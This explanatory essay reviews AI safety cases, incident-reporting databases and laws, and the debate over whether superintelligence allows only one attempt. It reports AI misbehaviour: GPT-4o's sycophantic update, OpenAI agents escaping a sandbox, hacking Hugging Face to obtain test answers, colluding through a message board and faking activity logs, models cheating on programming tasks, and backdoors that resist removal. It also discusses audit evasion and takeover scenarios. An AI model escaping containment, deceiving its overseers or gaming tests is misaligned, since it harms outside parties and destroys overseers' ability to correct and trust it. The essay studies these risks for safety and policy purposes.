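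Deliberately flawed models help to establish what the audits would catch, and the audits then support a claim about the real model. Much also depends on good experience with earlier models, which is reassuring only if the new model resembles them. It is disputed whether results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that safety cases for AI don't follow enough of the practice used in established industries. There, engineers identify the hazards, reduce the risk from each one, and only then write up the argument. In the AI versions, they argue, it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should look for. An influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If a model has a badly specified goal, to use their example,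 it is not obvious whether the goal counts as a hazard from the start or only once somebody can foresee harm on that scale.

They also object that most of this work focuses on the decision to release a model. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft makers test their planes too, but they rely mainly on engineering decisions made throughout the design, and would not argue that a plane is safe because it has not crashed in testing.

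Both criticisms are persuasive, and the first is more serious for this purpose. If a danger is missing from the initial list, no one will test for it, and the argument may still appear complete. Yet Feakins and colleagues do not show how to draw up a better list. Their example covers two dangers already familiar from earlier safety cases for AI: models that help with weapons of mass destruction and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. A systematic search such as STPA might find others, at least among the people and procedures around a model.

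Anthropic's report comes closest to a developer's reply. One of its eight claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways its models could cause a catastrophe. The report also lists reasons its conclusions might be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that a model's abilities may change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also examined how it trained the models, which partly answers the objection about release. But the claim that it has considered the important dangers is the hardest to support with tests, for the same reason that Lewis and colleagues thought a complete set of fault trees was impossible.

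Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues, who cite him, reply that this criticism describes safety cases done badly, as paperwork to justify a decision already made. But companies under commercial pressure may well do them badly, and a long document can make that harder to see.

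Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that British safety law eases this problem by letting a company accept some remaining risk, since it generally requires companies to reduce a risk only until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It is hard to see how this helps, because almost no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an unlimited loss. Somebody would still have to decide how small a chance is acceptable, and tests that can rule out only failure rates above one in several hundred will not settle that question.

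The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, considers tests before release necessary but wants developers to rely more on releasing models in stages, watching them in use, handling incidents and regularly renewing permission to operate. These measures would catch many failures that the tests missed, as long as the developer could still correct the model afterwards.

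## AI incident reporting: databases and laws

Tests before release miss some failures, so developers also have to learn from what their models do after release. They learn faster if they also hear about other companies' failures. Researchers have been building public databases of AI incidents since 2018, and governments have more recently begun to require reports of the most serious ones. Most of these databases and laws cover only incidents that have already caused harm.

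### Databases built from news stories

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database on the model of aviation's public accident records. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a published report of an incident, and editors review the submission. One entry concerns a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders.

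This database relies mainly on press reports, whereas aviation's records are written by specialist investigators. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents it held in March 2025. They accept the criticism that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors have tried to collect official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents since they began have one. Richards and colleagues think the database is more useful for studying who takes responsibility after a failure. They mention one study that did extract detailed lessons from public reports, listing 24 sources of risk behind a self-driving car's fatal collision with a pedestrian, but transport regulators had investigated that crash and published their findings.

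The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, finds incidents for its AI Incidents Monitor by following reputable news media. It counts an event as an incident only if there is actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, whose typical entries range from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, accepts near misses in principle, but an event that hurt nobody seldom makes the news. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) observed that such databases did not track near misses and gave comparatively little attention to catastrophic risks.

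### An update that flattered its users

Developers' own accounts can be much more instructive. OpenAI published a detailed one in May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

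OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well. For this update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but the company concluded that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was particularly misleading because people like flattery, and the trial measured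 whether they liked the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users posted examples of the flattery online, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, and block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when it could not measure them exactly.

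This failure was unusually easy to learn from. Ordinary users could see the harm within days and complained in public, and OpenAI could restore the old version. The failure was also likely to recur, because any company that trains a model on users' approval risks encouraging flattery. A test for flattery therefore remains useful for later models. If the update had instead made the model better at concealing something, the test results might have looked just as good, and users would not have complained so soon.

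### What the laws count as an incident

No law required OpenAI to publish that account, and the main current laws would probably not require a report of the incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the first US state law to require incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law use the same definition of a reportable event. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies instead to providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring.

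| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Article 73 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Large developers of advanced models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | The state | National authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
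| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 in the original Act |

California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The figure for New York comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Of these three duties, only California's is clearly in force. The EU's timetable is less certain because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems, some until August 2028. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

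The EU defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" excludes some of the most useful cases. If an AI system cut off a city's power and engineers restored it an hour later, the power cut would not meet the infrastructure criterion, although investigators could learn much from it.

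SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
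- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt, which matters a great deal if the first harm could be unrecoverable. Suppose a model would do no visible damage until it had copied itself to computers that its developer could not reach. If the law required a report only after an injury, the report would come too late for anyone to act on it. But the model would probably have to mislead its developer first, for instance by faking a record of what it had done. If the developer caught this deception, the clause would require a report while people could still switch the model off. Nuclear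 regulators similarly investigate stuck valves that have caused no damage.

However, the clause relies on the developer to notice the deception, so the better a model is at deceiving people, the fewer reports the developer will file. The developer also has to judge whether the risk has materially increased. If a model copied itself to outside computers without deceiving anyone or causing an injury, its developer would have no duty to tell California. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is stricter on this point, giving companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself to outside computers.

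SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months, even if no incident has occurred. This could reveal a danger before it causes harm, but only if the developer has thought to look for it.

### An attack that did not qualify

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging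 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials to break into its systems.

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

It was doubtful from the start whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) went through SB 53's four triggers. Three were not met because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. The fourth concerns deception. The models had tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but it was not yet public whether they had also tried to hide this. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion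 more narrowly, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought a material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet.

Mission Local reported that on 10 August a California emergency official told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had discovered a shared message board, around 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving the developer, so the findings strengthened the argument for a duty to report, which the official had already rejected.

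The case illustrates a flaw in the law's design. A developer must report only if the model was deceptive and the risk has increased, but those are things an investigation would establish. Arnold and Llerena want theft of a model and loss of control to be reportable even if nobody is harmed. More generally, they would require reports of events that are likely to change what people know about the risks, for example because they were unexpected. That seems a better rule for novel failures, which a list of known harms may not cover.

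### What the reports have taught so far

No lessons from reports filed under SB 53 are public yet. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a state portal, but CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Officials may pass them to the legislature and the governor. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the law requires it to be anonymised and aggregated. Few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to avoid identifying a company. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

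California's SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state reviews the reports, but the law does not create a body like the Chemical Safety Board to investigate why incidents happen.

Companies learned more from voluntary disclosure in 2026. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found the three cases, which it had previously missed, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It stopped its tests while it dealt with them. An Anthropic manager described the search at the same hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen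 SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later paused some internal work on another model, Astra, because of its hacking ability.

But a company that volunteers information can also decide how much to share. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. Those questions led the Chemical Safety Board to its most widely applicable lessons at Texas City. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

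California may soon require more. In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. So incidents have influenced policy, but mainly incidents that the reporting law did not cover.

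### Near misses and causes

The gaps extend beyond California. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026), a review, found that databases and laws disagree about whether a near miss is an incident. They also lack agreed rules for counting incidents. If the same fault recurs in a thousand copies of a model, one database might record a single incident and another a thousand. Without a common rule, the totals cannot show whether AI is becoming safer.

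Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this with AI. They describe the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage, though some researchers have begun adapting methods from other industries. One group has used language models to suggest causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. Another has developed a framework for incidents involving AI agents that distinguishes between faults in the system (such as in its training data), its circumstances (such as the tools it could use), and errors of reasoning. Investigators need detailed logs, which news stories do not include, to tell these apart.

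The review also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors could have missed more than a third of the known incidents, or noticed them later. The figure covers faults in running services, so it does not measure how often monitors overlook a model that is deliberately misbehaving. It also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Still, people rather than monitors noticed GPT-4o's flattery, and Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

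Requiring companies to report near misses would give them more reports to write and officials more to read, and officials could miss a serious warning among trivial ones. A badly designed duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, if only those that looked had anything to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing these problems by letting companies combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymised reports, and by setting minimum standards for risk assessments. These proposals are sensible, but the reports still need enough detail for another developer to recognise the same fault in its own systems.

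### Do small incidents warn of large ones?

One argument for these regimes is that nothing else shows how models behave in real use. OpenAI tested the flattering update and still released it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that because the technology changes so fast, governments that act early may entrench policies that do not work, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. Incident reports help by giving governments evidence sooner.

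Another argument is that large accidents usually follow smaller ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. The paper rejects the view that AI is too novel for the same lessons to apply, and objects to treating AI as a disaster in itself. The months before the Hugging Face attack fit this account fairly well. In April a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system, and it escaped and found a way onto the wider internet. OpenAI had also paused work on another model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, though the company disclosed this only the day before it announced its role in the attack. Developers therefore had some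 reason to expect an escape during a hacking test. Reports to a regulator would help only if someone then made the companies change their tests.

One main reason not to rely on incident reports is that AI models change quickly, so a remedy for one may not work on the next. A refinery or an aircraft, by contrast, stays much the same for decades. GPT-4o's flattery was likely to recur, but a fault that depended on one model's particular training might disappear with the next version, and most of the value of investigating it would then be lost.

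The other reason is that the harms people report may have little in common with the catastrophic ones. Investigators could learn a lot about fraud from a thousand deepfake scams, but very little about whether a capable model would resist being shut down. Even in the Hugging Face attack, the models were trying to pass a test, and people could stop them. A model trying to stay out of its developer's control might avoid causing any incident until people could no longer stop it.

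State lawmakers who called in September for a safety pact between AI companies described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The warning was useful because the agents left evidence, the damage was limited and OpenAI could still restrict its models. The most valuable reports for preventing an unrecoverable failure would describe events like this inside AI companies, before they affected any outsider. A list of every time a model tampered with its own monitoring, and which safeguard caught it, would be far more useful for this purpose than a complete record of the harm AI products have done.

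## The dispute over whether superintelligent AI allows only one attempt

People use tests, audits and incident reports to learn about AI systems that they can still switch off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that these lessons will not be enough for superintelligence, because its first serious failure would kill everyone who could learn from it. Some of his best-known critics accept that such a failure would be final, but disagree with him about how much people can learn beforehand and whether a single failure would have to be fatal.

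### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky set out the argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. It concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In outline:

1. Developers can learn from failed experiments only if the AI is too weak to kill everyone.
2. Sooner or later, somebody will run an AI that is strong enough.
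3. The methods meant to keep people safe at that point will have come from experiments on weaker AI, in different conditions.
4. If those methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them.

He called the moment in the second step the "first critical try". He does not think the problem is insoluble. He wrote that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

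In his essay *Irretrievability* (May 2026), Yudkowsky says developers will learn something from experiments on weaker AI, but not enough. Some critics had taken him to mean that such experiments teach nothing, a reading he rejects. His 2022 list also said that developers could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems.

He expects the lessons to carry over badly partly because an AI's situation changes along with its abilities. Lending someone ten dollars will not show whether they would be honest with a billion. Similarly, an AI that reasons well will know when it is too weak to defeat people, so its good behaviour at that stage is poor evidence of what it would do later. Models that suspect they are being tested already pose a milder version of this problem.

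He also warns that being able to recover from some mistakes within a project does not make the whole project recoverable. A shoe start-up can redesign its shoe many times, but the company usually gets only one chance to succeed before its money runs out.

The argument also depends on a premise about how well people understand AI. Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to design a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because careful engineering has to start from a design that should work according to established science, and no such design exists for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks none exists for superintelligence either, and concludes that nobody should try to build it with anything like current methods.

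### Viking 1: an update that prevented further updates

NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, but its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. By Yudkowsky's account, they sent an update on 11 November 1982 to change how the lander used its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and the engineers never regained contact.

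NASA's records support the outline of Yudkowsky's account. NASA blames "a faulty command sent from Earth" on that date for the loss of contact. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a press release from the laboratory that was trying to restore contact, describes months of unsuccessful commands but gives no cause. One detail in Yudkowsky's version looks wrong, though it does not affect his argument. He writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter, but NASA says the orbiter's last mission ended in July 1980, so the lander was probably communicating directly with Earth.

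The lander also had a backup program that would start transmitting without a command, and JPL engineers planned to listen for it on 5 May 1983. The program needed the antenna, so it too would have been useless if the antenna was pointing the wrong way. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it let an agent maintain both its own controls and the emergency stop, because one bad change could then disable both.

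The loss was modest, however, because Viking 1 had finished its primary mission in November 1976. NASA had expected its tracking network to keep monitoring the lander until 1994, so the faulty command meant losing about twelve years of extra data.

### Mars Observer: a precaution that may have backfired

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Yudkowsky describes valves leaking propellant vapour, then an explosion when the engine restarted for a course correction. He uses the case to show that careful engineers can fail at something new even when they know the physics and have tested the machine on the ground.

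The official account differs on the timing. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) found that controllers lost contact with the spacecraft while it was pressurising its fuel tanks, 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. They had programmed it to turn off its transmitter for ten minutes, to protect it from the shock of the explosive charges that opened the valves, and they never regained contact.

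The board therefore had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure. It considered about 60 explanations and eliminated most of them. The most probable was that nitrogen tetroxide, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, had leaked past two check valves during the journey and mixed with the fuel in a narrow pipe. The evidence supported this explanation but did not prove it, and the board could not rule out three others, including a short circuit. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that the silent transmitter also seriously hindered the laboratory's investigators.

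The leak had so long to develop because managers had changed the plan. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, NASA originally meant to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Other spacecraft had run into problems after early pressurisation, so in February 1992 managers postponed it until the spacecraft reached Mars. (CosmoQuest's *This Week in Space History* (2022) gives the original date as a month after launch.) Valves meant to work for a few days then had to work for eleven months. If the board was right about the leak, a precaution based on earlier incidents helped cause the loss of Mars Observer.

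The board's tests are less helpful to Yudkowsky. After the loss, JPL tested identical valves on Earth for up to about 300 hours, and they leaked a surprising amount. Even working valves could have let one or two grams through over eleven months, and the board calculated that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would be a serious concern. So engineers could have discovered the leak with less than two weeks of testing before launch, if they had thought to look for it.

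Reproducing the explosion was harder. Air Force researchers mixed the two chemicals in similar pipes, and in most tests the pressure did not jump, although one made steel tubing bulge. They could not simulate weightlessness, which the board thought probably mattered.

The board also criticised the project for relying too heavily on hardware, software and procedures from satellites with very different missions. NASA recorded this as a lesson for later projects. One example was fault-management software, partly derived from a military weather satellite, that the project had not fully understood.

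### How far the comparison holds

The two cases show that a project can have skilled engineers, reliable physics and a way to make repairs, and still fail permanently. They do not show how likely this is, because Yudkowsky chose missions that ended badly. He accepts that space probes built with this much care succeed more often than not. Viking 1 itself landed safely and did its main job.

NASA also survived both losses. Mars Observer could not be recovered, but CosmoQuest notes that its loss led to a more structured programme of Mars missions.

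AI is harder to test than a spacecraft in some ways and easier in others. An AI, unlike a valve, might behave better when engineers are watching it. But developers can run a model thousands of times, examine its internal activity and return to an earlier stage of training, whereas NASA had only one Mars Observer.

Yudkowsky's strongest point is that NASA's engineers knew the laws governing every pipe and valve on the spacecraft, while developers have no comparable knowledge of what happens inside a large AI model. If NASA could still overlook a leaking valve, developers will probably overlook more. But whether they do depends on how many mistakes they can find and correct before one is fatal.

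### Trial and error before the critical attempt

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that nobody could learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano argued that researchers already had simplified examples of alignment failures to study, as well as standards for understanding models, which they could not yet meet. He expected them to make a good deal of progress by ordinary trial and error.

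Christiano was more worried about companies' incentives. Failures usually force people to solve a technical problem, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Users complained about the flattery in OpenAI's update, but they would have had no reason to complain about a model that worked well and concealed a dangerous goal. He concluded that this makes the problem much harder for institutions but affects the science less.

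The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. They do this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. NASA sent two crews around the Moon before landing one. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that developers may not be able to practise this way, and that this claim needs its own argument.

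He also notes that having only one attempt need not be alarming. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical attempt in this sense, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but it almost certainly does not. We can infer from the number of attempts how bad a mistake would be, but not how likely it is.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has become much more alarmed since then. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes a lecture in Toronto on 9 November at which he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if companies continue as fast as possible. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

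Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) contrasts his recent warnings with his long-standing belief that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His views have changed, but he has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of experiments. In 2022 he already thought there was a good chance that AI would deliberately and irreversibly take power from people, and that the last stage of its development might take only months.

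Christiano's view has changed most on how much time he expects there to be. A company that takes two months to find and fix a fault can do so 18 times in three years but only six times in one. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better grading of models' work in training to help for the next few generations, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves as progress accelerates.

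### Bowman's plan to catch and correct mistakes

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 plan by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, openly relies on trial and error. It is meant for early AI systems that are roughly as capable as human experts and might automate much of AI research.

Developers would train a model and audit it at several stages using many methods, so one team might examine its internal activity while another tries to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once the warnings stopped, they would start using the model and keep monitoring it. Anthropic had already done something similar with Claude 3.7, when it found early versions cheating on programming tasks and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

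The plan assumes that developers will reach a model that shows no warning signs after fairly few rounds, and that this model will very probably be aligned. Bowman thinks about half a dozen well-built methods would be enough at this level of ability, because a misaligned model would have to evade all of them at once.

How far developers can trust the final model also depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing every audit, and a sound model always passes. If half of all training attempts produce a sound model, only about 5% of the models that pass will be flawed. If one attempt in 20 produces a sound model, about half of those that pass will be flawed, even with the same audits. On average, developers would need about two attempts to get a passing model in the first case and ten in the second, so a long series of failed audits suggests that the model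 that finally passes is more likely to be flawed.

These figures assume that nothing changes between attempts. Later models should be better if developers correct the real cause each time, but developers who only remove the symptoms may select a model that is good at evading the audits. Bowman acknowledges this danger. He thinks developers with excellent and varied methods might safely repeat the process thousands of times, but that with only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many.

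Bowman expects the plan to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. He hopes that early systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. This postpones Yudkowsky's problem without removing it. If those systems were misaligned and nobody noticed, they could sabotage the research that their successors' safety depended on. Handing over the research could therefore be a critical attempt even if those systems were too weak to kill everyone.

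### When safeguards fail together

Bowman wants his audit methods to be largely independent, so that a model that evades one will probably fail another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show the effect of independence with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards will fail together one time in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 10%, the same as for a single safeguard.

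Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each audit method independently misses 20% of ordinary flawed models, but a few flawed models can evade every method. The table shows the chance that a flawed model gets through.

| Share of flawed models that evade every method | Chance of passing six methods | Chance of passing twelve methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 15,625 | 1 in 244 million |
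| 1% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

If 1% of flawed models can evade every method of a given kind, the chance that six such methods miss a flaw rises more than 150-fold. Adding six more would barely help, but adding one new method that caught half of the evasive models would roughly halve the risk.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They studied ways of training or altering a model, not of auditing it, so their results do not directly test Bowman's plan. Training a model on people's ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are three of the cheapest techniques, and they have almost all of their weaknesses in common. Companies can easily add them to their usual training, but for that reason they also share that training's weaknesses.

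Other combinations looked more promising. In one technique, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it could fail if they colluded. Another technique alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It does not require AIs to avoid colluding, but a model that had become deceptive early in training might defeat it. The two techniques cover many of each other's weaknesses, although nobody knows how well the debates would work in a leading model.

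These ratings are Dung and Mai's own tentative judgements, not experimental results. But they do cite a shared failure from a 2024 experiment. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and three standard techniques used together could not reliably remove the behaviour. Dung and Mai also think that six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its alignment training in dangerous ways, which is largely what Yudkowsky's argument is about.

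### Do results transfer from weaker to stronger AI?

Christiano objected in 2022 that developers would keep training as abilities gradually increased, so each model would differ only slightly from the last. They would not align a weak model and then suddenly leap to a much stronger one. Yudkowsky replies that there would still be a first moment when AI could kill everyone if it tried. Both could be right, because an AI that becomes slightly more capable may gain options it never had before, just as a party that wins one more seat may gain a majority.

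Some evidence favours Christiano. Dung and Mai describe a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained by a weaker supervisor often outperformed it, though not on every task. This suggests that a model can learn what its supervisor intended and not just copy the supervisor's mistakes, although the models in this study had no reason to resist training.

Christiano also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. If they do, they will probably make the fastest progress on failures they can measure in small models, because they can tell whether a fix worked. That progress would not show that the same fixes work on a model capable of taking over, or on failures that nobody knows how to measure.

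Some findings do not even carry over from one version of a model to the next. For example, peralice's line about a benchmark changed Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour far more than its predecessor's, so studying only the older model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the newer one.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a position between the two sides. In a June interview summarised by Reed (2026), Irving said AI companies' alignment plans might work, but there was no compelling evidence they would keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI.

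Developers could collect better evidence by predicting, before they train each new model, which fixes from the last one will still work. If their predictions kept coming true, they would have more reason to trust gradual learning, but they would still have to extrapolate to the first model that could take over. The physicists who concluded that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere also went beyond anything they had tested, but they had a reliable theory.

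### Does serious misalignment show itself early?

In reply to Yudkowsky's list, Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, wrote that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods. The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs and investigators found out.

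Yudkowsky's 2022 list includes a less hopeful argument about the order in which problems will appear. One problem is that an AI may learn to look aligned in order to deceive its developers. He guessed that this would appear about halfway through the sequence. If so, about half of the problems will appear only once models may already be hiding them.

Christiano found this misleading. He wrote that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the remaining problems. If they don't solve it, people die whatever other problems remain. This is a good reply as long as there is enough time. If ten serious problems remained after deception, and developers had an independent 90% chance of solving each one in time, their chance of solving all ten would be only about 35%.

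Bowman wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is encouraging evidence that many flaws appear early, but it does not show that all of them do, because nobody would have recorded a flaw that was impossible to catch.

Developers could partly check this by applying each new audit method to their old models. If they kept finding serious flaws that the original audits had missed, the good record would be much less reassuring. If they found very few, Marks's optimism would have better support, at least for models no more capable than those checked.

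### Could people contain a failure?

Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical attempt. He starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. He describes four ways AI systems could have this ability, and thinks people have a better chance of preventing some than others.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | Prospects for prevention |
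|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries to take over | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs acting together | They all try, and coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at around the same time | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating is not enough |
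| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | They all seek power at some point, and people do not correct this | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to respond |

Once AI systems have the power to take over, people's safety depends on whether the systems choose to use it. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever gains this power, but he expects that some group of AIs eventually will if AI development continues unabated.

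Recent incidents show why several AIs may be a poor safeguard against one another. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheating without a common plan, which is closer to Carlsmith's third case. None of these agents was close to being able to take over the world, so the incidents show only that AI agents can misbehave together.

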